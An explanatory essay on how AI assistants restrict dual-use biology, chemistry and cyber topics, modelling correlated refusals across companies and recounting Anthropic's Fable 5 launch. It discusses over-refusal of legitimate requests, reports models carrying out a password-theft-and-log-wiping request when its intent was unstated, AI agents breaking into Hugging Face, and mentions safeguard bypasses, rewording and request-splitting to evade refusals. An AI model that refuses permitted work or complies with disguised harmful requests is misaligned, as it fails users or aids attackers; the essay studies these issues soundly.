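# The Combined Effects of AI Assistants Restricting the Same Dual-Use Topics

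## What does it mean for an AI assistant to restrict a dual-use topic?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions on almost any subject. A handful of companies run the most capable assistants and limit the help they give in a few fields, especially parts of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. These fields contain many dual-use topics, which are subjects whose knowledge or methods can be used for both good and harm.

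Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives a harmless example from biology in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). To develop the blood-pressure drug captopril, scientists isolated the toxic components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common security flaws. The code's owner needs the list of flaws to repair them, but an intruder could use the same list to break in. The two might type the same words, and the intruder has good reason to sound like the owner. So the company that makes the assistant has to set a rule for the request while knowing very little about the person making it.

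### The forms a restriction takes

The simplest form of restriction is the trained refusal. During training, the developer rewards the model for turning down certain kinds of request, so the refusal is built into the model itself. The user sees a short apology. *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, published by ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, gives the stock phrase as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that."

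A classifier block comes from a safety classifier, a smaller AI system separate from the main model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges to fall in a restricted category. It can stop an answer that the main model would have given. On OpenAI's products, the user may first notice a delay. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, the answer continues if it passes an extra automated check, and otherwise the product may not return it. One message OpenAI has used is "This content can't be shown". The company suggests trying again with a narrower request, and adds that a notice about an extra check does not by itself mean the user broke a rule. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Anthropic's classifiers also read the files, search results and stored memories that the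 model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

Refusal here means that an assistant, by policy, does not give the substance of what the user requested, whether the model declines or a filter blocks the answer.

With a fallback, the company sends the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, and its successors work this way. Most flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, and most flagged requests about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, then an answer labeled with the name of the model that produced it, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. The weaker model has its own safeguards and may refuse too. Software developers who connect to Claude through its programming interface must set up a fallback themselves; otherwise, they get a code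 giving the reason the request was stopped. OpenAI has also used fallbacks, and its *Cyber Safety* describes routing suspicious traffic from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber tasks.

How much a fallback limits the user depends on the question. Someone who wants a lab result explained may never notice the difference, but a drug designer will. In August 2026, Anthropic itself described Fable as not yet usable for professional biology research.

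An assistant can also restrict a topic by giving a vaguer answer, which OpenAI calls a "safe completion". In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the exact electrical set-up to ignite fireworks from a distance. An older model, o3, supplied the full calculation. GPT-5 declined to give specifics, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the vendor. The models respond differently because OpenAI changed its training, which now penalises answers that violate its safety policies, more heavily for worse violations, and rewards the remaining answers for being helpful. This teaches the model to look for the most useful answer the policy allows, whereas older training taught models to choose between full help and none.

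A yes-or-no count of refusals misses partial, hedged answers. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models handle biological research questions, sorts answers on a five-step scale: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal (the model answers a different or narrower question), direct refusal, and no usable response. Half of the 18 leading models it compared often gave partial, hedged help on the most sensitive questions.

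A partial answer usually carries some sign that something is missing, but it does not have to. In June 2026 Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, drew attention to a passage in the technical documentation for Fable 5. Anthropic had made Claude less effective, without telling users, on requests about building advanced AI models. The restriction did not concern biology or hacking, but it showed that a company can weaken answers invisibly. After an outcry Anthropic apologised and, as Willison reported a day after the first post, turned the restriction into a visible fallback.

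The harshest measure is to close the account, since the user then loses help on every topic. Anthropic warns users whose prompts it believes violate its policy and may ban repeat offenders. Banned users can still log in to appeal, delete the account and, with some limits, export data. For cybersecurity, OpenAI may take the milder step of temporarily limiting access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity. It acknowledges that legitimate security research sometimes triggers these limits.

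### Two kinds of error and one threshold

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless or legitimate request, and under-refusal means answering a request that the assistant should have refused. A company would like to avoid both, but the usual way of reducing one increases the other.

A company might restrict a dual-use topic by using a classifier to score how likely each request is to be harmful, then blocking every request that scores above a threshold. No threshold separates harmful requests from harmless ones without errors, because their scores overlap on dual-use topics, where a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can ask very similar things. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and raising it lets more of both through. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, found this pattern in cybersecurity, where the models that most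 reliably refused risky requests also refused many safe ones.

The worse the harm a request could lead to, the more harmless requests it makes sense for a company to block, so the company might set its threshold for blocking very low. Suppose, using invented numbers, that blocking a harmless request does 1 unit of harm and answering a harmful one does 999. If a request has probability *p* of being harmful, answering it does 999*p* units of expected harm, and blocking it does 1 − *p*. Blocking therefore does less expected harm whenever *p* is above 1 in 1,000. About 999 in every 1,000 requests just above that threshold are harmless, and the company would still block them.

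A safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that a company blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic, for example, launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false alarms and accepted them because it thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

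A better classifier can ease the trade-off by separating the two groups of scores more clearly. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to specify in detail which benign uses are exempt, and retrained it on new examples. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent. Anthropic said only that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research requests, and did not report how many more of these it misses, if any.

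The harm a missed request can do depends on uplift, which is how much using an AI system increases a person's ability to do something, here usually to cause harm. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it was worried about help that malicious actors could not have got from other sources, such as search engines. By that standard, an answer that only repeats a textbook gives little uplift, even if its subject is alarming.

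A person whom an assistant refuses may be able to use an open-weight model or join a trusted access programme. An open-weight model has public parameters (the numbers that training produces), so anyone can run or alter it without the developer's filters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading closed ones. A trusted access programme gives vetted users a less restricted version of a model. OpenAI's programme for security work starts with an identity check, and Anthropic has programmes for security professionals and life-science organisations.

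### From one assistant to all of them

The calculation above treats the company's assistant as the only one, but a user whom it turns away can ask another. Wrongly blocking a harmless user therefore does less harm than the calculation suggests, and correctly blocking a malicious user prevents less.

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a case from September 2026 in which a researcher put one laboratory question to two Claude models and four open-weight models. The question was about a method for breaking open human cells in patient samples, which makes it easier to read the DNA of any microbes present. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The other five models answered, in between 3 and 27 minutes. A colleague who is an expert in the method gave two of the open-weight answers 85 per cent and the answer from Opus 5, the other Claude model, 75 per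 cent. The whole comparison cost $4.59. With one question and one grader, it is weak evidence about which models are best, but it shows that a refusal can cause little delay or expense for someone who has alternatives and knows how to use them.

If the other five models had also refused, the researcher would have faced a joint refusal, in which every assistant a person could use refuses the same request. Each company might have had the same sensible reason for its own policy, but the researcher would still have had no assistant to ask. A policy that is reasonable for one assistant can therefore have quite different effects when all of them adopt it. The question is how a shared policy affects misuse and how it affects everyone else.

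Philosophers and computer scientists have argued over a similar problem in hiring, called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that when everyone uses the same algorithm, the overall quality of decisions can fall, even if that algorithm is the more accurate choice for any single user. The paper models the ranking of job applicants, so it warns of a similar risk for refusals only by analogy.

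In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) mostly reject the familiar complaint that an applicant whom a shared algorithm rejects once will be rejected everywhere. They argue that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. They grant that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, applicants would do better when firms used different algorithms. But that would require more jobs to exist, and they see no reason to expect that.

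Refusals look much more like the exception, because answers are not scarce in the way jobs are. An assistant can help one chemist without turning another away. Variety among assistants therefore gives harmless users more chances of getting an answer. Malicious users get more chances too, so the hiring debate cannot settle the matter.

### Same topics, same lines, same mistakes

People who say that AI assistants "all restrict the same things" may mean any of three things, and the differences matter for what follows.

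Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict biology and cybersecurity, but a user can infer little from this about whether either company's assistant will answer a given question. Policies differ even within one company. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 passes dual-use biology requests to Opus 5, which has no such fallback.

Saying that assistants draw the same line within a topic is a stronger claim than saying they restrict the same topic. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) divide biological questions into a very narrow set that could contribute to a catastrophe, a wider set about risky but legitimate research that they would open to verified scientists, and a broad set that assistants should always answer. A company that refuses only the first set and one that refuses the first two both "restrict biology", but a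 graduate student without credentials gets far more help from the first company. In cybersecurity, Saebo and colleagues similarly distinguish between explaining a flaw, demonstrating it and building a working attack, and they deliberately leave the acceptable level of risk adjustable. Marshall and colleagues would like companies to agree on a minimum standard, so that nobody can piece together from several assistants what no single one would provide. That agreement still seems distant. In *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological tasks, refusal rates varied so much between providers that the paper found no consensus on how much research value to trade for safety.

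Finally, assistants may make the same mistakes. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two versions of a request to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, copy them and wipe the logs. The versions differed only in their opening words. All three models refused the version that announced a bad purpose, which seems reasonable, but they all made the mistake of carrying out the version without that announcement. The same sensitivity to wording can lead assistants to refuse harmless requests that contain an alarming keyword, when the underlying science doesn't justify a refusal.

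AI assistants can make the same mistakes without following the same policies. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) studied "outcome homogenization", where the same individuals or groups get a bad result from every decision-maker. In tests on standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably increased outcome homogenization, while sharing an underlying model had mixed effects. The tests did not include chatbots, but AI companies' assistants could plausibly develop overlapping errors in a similar way.

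All three kinds of sameness can produce correlated refusal, a tendency of different assistants to refuse the same requests more often than they would if they decided independently, but they call for different remedies. If two companies set the same policy on what to refuse but their assistants make mistakes on different requests, a person wrongly refused by one can still try the other. If the assistants make mistakes on the same requests, trying the other doesn't help, and making the written policies differ may not help either.

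## How do many separate refusals add up?

A user gets no answer only if every assistant they can reach refuses. When assistants tend to refuse the same requests, this happens to more users, both malicious and legitimate.

### Four assistants and one request

Suppose a person can use four assistants, each of which refuses a harmless request with probability 0.2 and a hazardous one with probability 0.95. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same with others.

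If the four assistants decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse a request is the product of their individual chances of refusing. For the harmless request, that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, so all four refuse fewer than 2 such requests in 1,000. For the hazardous request, it is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.81. Each assistant alone answers 5 per cent of hazardous requests, but someone who tries all four gets an answer to about 19 per cent.

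If the four assistants are copies of one another, asking the other three gains the user nothing. The chance that all four refuse is then the same as the chance that one does, which is 0.2 for the harmless request and 0.95 for the hazardous one.

Real assistants presumably fall somewhere in between. To represent that, say that with probability *c* all the assistants follow one common rule on a request, and otherwise they decide independently. If there are *n* assistants and each refuses with probability *r*, then:

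joint refusal = *c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × *r*ⁿ

| How the assistants decide | Joint refusal, harmless request | Joint refusal, hazardous request |
|---|---|---|
| Four, independently (*c* = 0) | 0.0016 | 0.81 |
| Four, with a common rule half the time (*c* = 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Four copies (*c* = 1) | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Any of these, plus a fifth that refuses 1 request in 100 | at most 0.01 | at most 0.01 |

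Going from independence to copies stops another 13.5 of every 100 hazardous requests and blocks another 19.8 of every 100 harmless ones. Whether this reduces total harm depends on how common hazardous requests are and how much harm they do. In the earlier threshold example, answering a harmful request did 999 units of harm and blocking a harmless one did 1. With those values, and with users who always try all four assistants, copies do less harm than independence if more than about 1 request in 680 is hazardous, and more harm if hazardous requests are rarer. Both kinds of joint refusal rise linearly with *c*, so an intermediate value never does less harm than both extremes.

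The difference grows with more assistants. The probability that all of them refuse a hazardous request falls to 0.60 with ten independent assistants but stays at 0.95 with ten copies of the same one. A user can also reword a request and ask the same assistant again, which is a little like asking more assistants.

The last row of the table follows from the fact that joint refusal can never be more common than refusal by the most permissive assistant in the group. One assistant that answers nearly everything therefore removes almost all of the protection and almost all of the lockout, however strict and well coordinated the others are. An open-weight model run without filters could have this effect.

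### What the simple model leaves out

Many people use only one assistant, so their chance of a wrongful refusal is 20 per cent whatever the correlation. If half of all legitimate users are like this, making the assistants independent only cuts the share left without an answer from 20 per cent to about 10. A malicious user who gives up after one refusal fails 95 per cent of the time in every version of the model. Correlation matters only for people who try several assistants, and someone with a serious plan to do harm will probably try harder than a student curious about a homework question.

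To try another assistant, a user may have to open an account, pay for a subscription, upload the files again and check the work of an unfamiliar model. Correlation makes that effort less likely to succeed. When the assistants are independent, a legitimate user who has been refused once has an 80 per cent chance of getting an answer from the next assistant. At *c* = 0.5 the chance is only 40 per cent, because the first refusal may have come from a rule the assistants share. After two refusals, the chance that a third assistant will answer is about 13 per cent. A sensible person might well stop there, though some of those who stop would have got an answer from a later assistant.

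The model also covers only one request, but a research project may involve dozens. Suppose a project needs answers to ten harmless questions, and refusal of one doesn't change the chance that another is refused. The chance that at least one of the ten meets a joint refusal is about 1.6 per cent with independent assistants and 89 per cent with copies. In practice, questions from one project share a vocabulary, so refusals will cluster and the 89 per cent is too high. But a scientist will still be far more likely to run into a shared rule over a whole project than on a single question.

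The same arithmetic is more reassuring when applied to a malicious user with a long project. If the project requires five hazardous answers, a person who tries four independent assistants for each one gets all five only about 2 times in 10,000. Bunching raises the malicious user's chances, because wording that gets past the safeguards once may well do so again.

Finally, the model treats all answers as equally good. A legitimate user's loss is the gap in quality between the best assistant and the best one that answers. Suppose four assistants would score 90, 85, 60 and 40 out of 100 on some question. If only the strongest refuses, the user loses 5 points. If the three strongest refuse, the user loses 50. The count of joint refusals would be zero in both cases, because at least one assistant still answers.

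The same gap measures how much protection remains when a weak assistant answers everything. A malicious user gets only the help that the weak assistant can give. If the best unrestricted model is several months behind the leading models, refusals by the leading models can delay access to a given level of help by about that long. The permissive assistant in the table therefore cancels protection and lockout only for tasks within its ability.

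### Monoculture and how to measure it

Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled algorithmic monoculture in hiring and showed how a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, choosing in a random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own method or with a more accurate shared algorithm.

If both firms use the shared algorithm, the firm that chooses later gets the candidate the algorithm ranked next. If both use private methods, the later firm evaluates the remaining candidates independently, and its mistakes differ from its rival's. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, this independent evaluation can be worth more than the shared algorithm's extra accuracy. Yet each firm does better by choosing the shared algorithm, whatever the other does, so both choose it and end up with worse hires on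 average. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in another model of a hiring market, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave threat to overall welfare there.

A second assistant similarly gives the user a fresh judgment on the request. Because the user needs only one assistant to agree, the second judgment can overturn a refusal, whether that refusal was wrong or right, but it can't block help that another assistant has agreed to give.

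Kleinberg and Raghavan treat the lockout of particular people as a separate worry, and Bommasani's *Picking on the Same Person* measures it with the homogenization ratio. This is the observed rate at which every decision-maker fails the same person, divided by the rate expected if their failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means these joint failures are as common as chance would make them, and a higher ratio means they are more common than that.

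In the four-assistant example with *c* = 0.5, the ratio is 0.1008 divided by 0.0016, or 63, for harmless requests and 1.08 for hazardous ones. The correlation is the same in both cases, but four independent assistants would already all refuse most hazardous requests, which leaves little room for the ratio to rise. In percentage points, correlation raises joint refusal by similar amounts, about 10 for harmless requests and about 7 for hazardous ones. The ratios alone can make correlation look almost entirely harmful, so they are best reported with the plain rates.

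A company cannot work out joint refusal from its own error rate. In its data-sharing tests, *Picking on the Same Person* found that models trained on the same records failed together more often, even though their error rates were nearly identical to those of models that were not. If four companies each published an accurate over-refusal rate of 20 per cent, a reader would still not know whether joint refusal was closer to 0.16 per cent or to 20 per cent.

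Joint rejection above the chance rate also happens outside the laboratory. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes records of 3.4 million people who applied for jobs at 156 employers. All the employers screened applicants with algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics, which scores people on how they play online games. Among applicants who tried for ten positions, the algorithms rejected 4 per cent from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. The researchers ran the same test on data from an earlier study, which had sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American firms with no single vendor in common. In that data, the rate of joint rejection was close to what independent decisions would produce.

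Bommasani and colleagues also asked pymetrics to score about 900 of the applicants with 495 of its models. Each applicant would have got a recommendation from at least 52 models. The models differed even within one vendor, but an applicant had to search widely to benefit. Applicants would need to try about 25 positions to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 1 in 1,000, compared with 10 if the models were independent. A job-seeker might manage 25 applications, but a chemist who needs a leading AI model has only a handful of companies to try.

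### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

The leading assistants come from rival companies, unlike the pymetrics models, which came from one, but even language models from different companies make similar errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers that more than 350 models gave to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When both models in a pair got a question wrong on the Helm leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. On the leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 13 per cent.

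Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both erred. Even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these links, the more accurate two models were, the more their remaining mistakes coincided. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both missed, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

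They also simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms and 20 different models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, the figure would have been about 0.3 per cent. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, in which case their low rankings were correct.

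The comparison has a deeper problem. Some questions are harder than others, and two models that both get the hard ones wrong will agree more than chance predicts even if neither influences the other. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards, adjusting for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. They also proved that a flexible enough account of the questions and the models can explain away any pattern of agreement.

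The similarity may still be real. The analysis has to estimate question difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models are alike, a shared blind spot looks the same as a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, those models appeared unrelated, and the connection showed up only after the researchers added other companies' models. In a richer analysis of the Hugging Face data, models still clustered by developer and model family, which Jo and colleagues accept as real monoculture.

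For refusals, the equivalent of difficulty is how alarming a request sounds. Suppose a quarter of harmless requests contain frightening words, and each of the four assistants independently refuses 80 per cent of those and none of the rest. Each assistant then refuses 20 per cent of harmless requests overall, as before, and all four refuse 0.25 × 0.8⁴, or about 10 per cent. A common rule produced almost the same rate at *c* = 0.5, but these assistants share no rule. Someone refused by all four is equally stuck in both cases, so the plain rate of joint refusal is the right measure of harm. The choice of baseline matters for finding the cause. If the cause is frightening words, rewording the request may be enough to get an answer.

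Models can also make similar errors without locking many people out. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested 50 language models, from small open ones to leading commercial ones, on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The models did behave similarly, but they rarely all failed the same person. Changing the prompt also changed a single model's results somewhat, which fits the idea that a user can sometimes get around a refusal by rephrasing the request.

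It is uncertain how far these findings apply to refusals, because the studies measured wrong answers and predictions. A company can set its refusals through policies and classifiers that have little to do with how well its model answers exam questions. Still, the studies make it unsafe to assume that assistants from different companies err independently. Estimating *c* requires comparing their refusals directly.

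### The unilateralist's curse

There is also an argument for creating correlation on purpose, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg made in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally makes a discovery that might help someone build a weapon, but might also help people defend against one. Most of the group think publishing is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

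Each scientist means well and is trying to judge whether publication would do more good than harm, but each may be somewhat wrong. If any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and that person's optimism may well be mistaken. The risk grows with the size of the group. If each member has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that a harmful action is a good idea, the chance that somebody acts is 5 per cent with one person, 19 per cent with 4 and 64 per cent with 20. The figure for 4 is the same as the share of hazardous requests that got past the four independent assistants.

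Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in this position should lean towards conformity. The group could discuss the matter and pool their evidence before anyone acts. Failing that, each member could reason that if nobody else has acted, the others have probably judged the action harmful, and so demand stronger evidence before going ahead. Or they could all defer to a vote or an agreed authority. An AI company doing the same would refuse a request that its own assistant would otherwise have answered, because every competitor refuses it.

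The argument depends on everyone in the group wanting the same thing and differing only in judgement, which is only partly true of AI companies. They also want customers, so a company might answer a risky request because refusing would lose business. This is a further reason for an agreement, but a promise to think harder about other people's views would not be enough to sustain it.

The argument also rests on the assumption that one member's action takes full effect at once and cannot be undone. Publishing a discovery fits this assumption, and so does releasing an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall the copies. But a single answer from a hosted assistant reaches one user, and the company can change its safeguards the next day. The curse is therefore much weaker for ordinary refusals than for the decision to release a model. It is weaker still when the answer is already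 in a textbook and the marginal risk is close to zero.

The curse concerns actions that really are harmful. When an action is good, having many independent judges helps, because only one of them needs to see that it is worth taking. Four independent assistants between them answer 99.84 per cent of harmless requests and 19 per cent of hazardous ones, in both cases because a request succeeds if any one of them answers it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg also describe the reverse problem, in which any one member of a group can veto a good project and too few go ahead. A shared rule for assistants can create this kind of veto, since whoever writes it can close off a topic on all of them.

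In principle, pooling judgements could do better than copying one company's rule. Suppose all four assistants refused a request whenever at least three of them would have refused it alone. If their errors were independent, they would refuse 2.7 per cent of harmless requests and 98.6 per cent of hazardous ones. Both figures are better than those for four copies of one assistant, though legitimate users would still do better with four assistants deciding separately. Hedden and Raghavan, who defend monoculture, argue more generally that a single system combining many different algorithms can do at least as well as the same algorithms used separately, and often better. They say it is unclear whether anyone can build such a system in practice.

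A vote helps when the voters make different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models a multiple-choice test. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right. The best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3 per cent, because models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. If assistants misjudge harmless requests in a similar way, a vote among them would mostly repeat their shared mistakes.

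## Why do AI companies restrict the same topics?

The leading AI companies have all singled out biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks as dangers to guard against, although no law gives them a list of questions that their assistants must refuse. They write their safety policies to a common pattern, deal with the same governments and testers, and would suffer in similar ways from a scandal. These similarities push them towards restricting the same topics, but leave each company fairly free to decide which questions within a topic its assistant will answer.

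### A shared list of dangers

Many leading AI developers publish a frontier safety policy explaining how they will handle the most severe risks from their most advanced models. METR, a nonprofit that tests such models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these documents. They have much the same structure. The company names the main dangers, decides how capable a model must be before each one becomes serious, tests new models against those levels, and adds safeguards to any model that reaches them.

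AI companies' written policies cover largely the same dangers. In the versions METR compared, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set a threshold for help with biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set one for cyberattacks, while Anthropic only promised to keep studying them. Anthropic later launched Fable 5 with a very strict cyber classifier anyway, so a company's written policy is at best a rough guide to what its assistant refuses.

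The companies also discuss risks with each other. OpenAI and other leading developers started an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI uses it to work with rivals on cyber threats. According to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member has published a policy that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

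Legislators and regulators have since adopted much the same list. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, asks developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Examples include a model giving expert-level help with the same kinds of weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers those weapons.

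A company that has to satisfy several such rules saves trouble by using their categories. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, almost exactly California's definition. Its four risk domains, as listed in Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, match the four in the EU code. METR (2025) has written a sample policy for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU code, which any company is free to copy. Company policies probably influenced the rules too, since the first company policy dates from September 2023, before any of these rules took effect.

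The rules mostly require companies to plan, test and report. They let each company decide whether its assistant answers a question about a virus. California's definition also excludes harm from information that people can already find in similar form, so it gives companies little reason to refuse a question that textbooks answer.

Older official lists are more specific. The US select agent list names several dozen viruses, bacteria, fungi and toxins that laboratories may hold only under federal supervision, and the Chemical Weapons Convention includes schedules of chemicals. A company that uses such a list doesn't have to decide for itself which organisms are dangerous, and its testers can base their questions on the entries. Two companies that start from the same list will tend to flag the same names. But Anthropic has described its biology rules only in outline, so it is plausible but unconfirmed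 that the lists influenced its classifier. In any case, Fable 5's restrictions cover whole fields of research, far more than any list of organisms would require.

Outside testers may also make the companies' restrictions more alike. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office, tests models from several developers, and private firms do similar work. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* links to a report that traces incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to errors by a single testing firm, Irregular. Irregular also employs most of the team behind the cybersecurity framework by Linder and colleagues. If several companies measure their safeguards with questions from the same few testers, they will probably fix the same weaknesses and overlook the same others.

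Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity also leads companies to restrict the same topics. A company could be sued if its assistant helped with an attack, whereas a wrongly refused student will just be annoyed. The legal evidence so far mostly concerns a different kind of harm. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that OpenAI faces a class action because its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. That lawsuit is about what AI systems did on their own, and it is still unclear whether a court would hold a company liable for answering a user's question about chemistry.

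### Imagining everyone who might ask

Companies can also reach the same refusals by reasoning the same way. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a public document on how the company wants Claude to behave, recommends that Claude handle doubtful requests by imagining everyone who might plausibly send the message and choosing the response that would be best across all of them. Because many people may send nearly identical messages, each answer is in effect a policy. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million means harm, while others are fine to answer even if most senders mean harm, because the possible harm is small or the benefit large.

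This is the earlier threshold calculation, using the share of senders who are malicious instead of the probability that one sender is. It shows where companies will agree. Suppose one company uses the earlier numbers and blocks any message for which more than 1 sender in 1,000 is malicious. Another thinks the harm is about a tenth as large, so it blocks above 1 in 100. Both companies refuse if 1 sender in 20 is malicious, and both answer if 1 in 10,000 is. They differ only when the share falls between their thresholds, such as 1 in 200. Companies that disagree tenfold about the harm therefore still make the same decision on many requests.

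Linder and colleagues turn this reasoning into a set of ratings for cybersecurity. Their experts ignore the user's stated intent and rate how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for it. The last rating is largely an estimate of who is in the imagined crowd. In the earlier example of searching a company's cloud storage for passwords and wiping the logs, the experts judged that few legitimate users would ask for both, which counts in favour of refusal even if the request begins politely.

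The same ratings show that a ban on a whole topic covers requests that differ widely in how much they help an attacker. Scanning private code for common flaws contributes little to an attack, writing a working attack for each flaw contributes a good deal more, and finding vulnerable targets and running the attack is nearly the whole job. Linder and colleagues criticise policies that treat all of these requests as one forbidden subject. They don't say at which step a company should stop helping, because that depends on how much risk the company will tolerate. They also concede that an attacker can split a job into requests that each look harmless, and that rating each request separately won't detect this.

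### How Anthropic drew the line for Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, so Anthropic added classifiers to it. The Decoder reported that they targeted three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, in which outsiders use a model's answers to copy its abilities. Rather than delay the launch, Anthropic blocked Fable from answering almost all biology requests and sent them to an older model, Opus 4.8.

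Anthropic's main reason was that Fable could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, so it might give a malicious user abilities they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic also cited a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and warned that access to the most advanced models could speed up those programmes.

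Within a day, customers were complaining that harmless questions were being refused, as Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Anthropic had said that the classifiers left more than 95 per cent of sessions unaffected, but that could be true even if some users were blocked completely. If 2 per cent of sessions concerned biology, Anthropic could have blocked all of them and still left 98 per cent unaffected.

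Then the US government intervened over cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials, Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

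Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass exposed nothing unusual. In the company's tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one demonstration attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it had outside support. Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS that many security experts who had seen the report thought the government had overreacted. Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter complaining that the order had taken the best models away from defenders.

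Anthropic tightened its safeguards anyway by training a new cyber classifier. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

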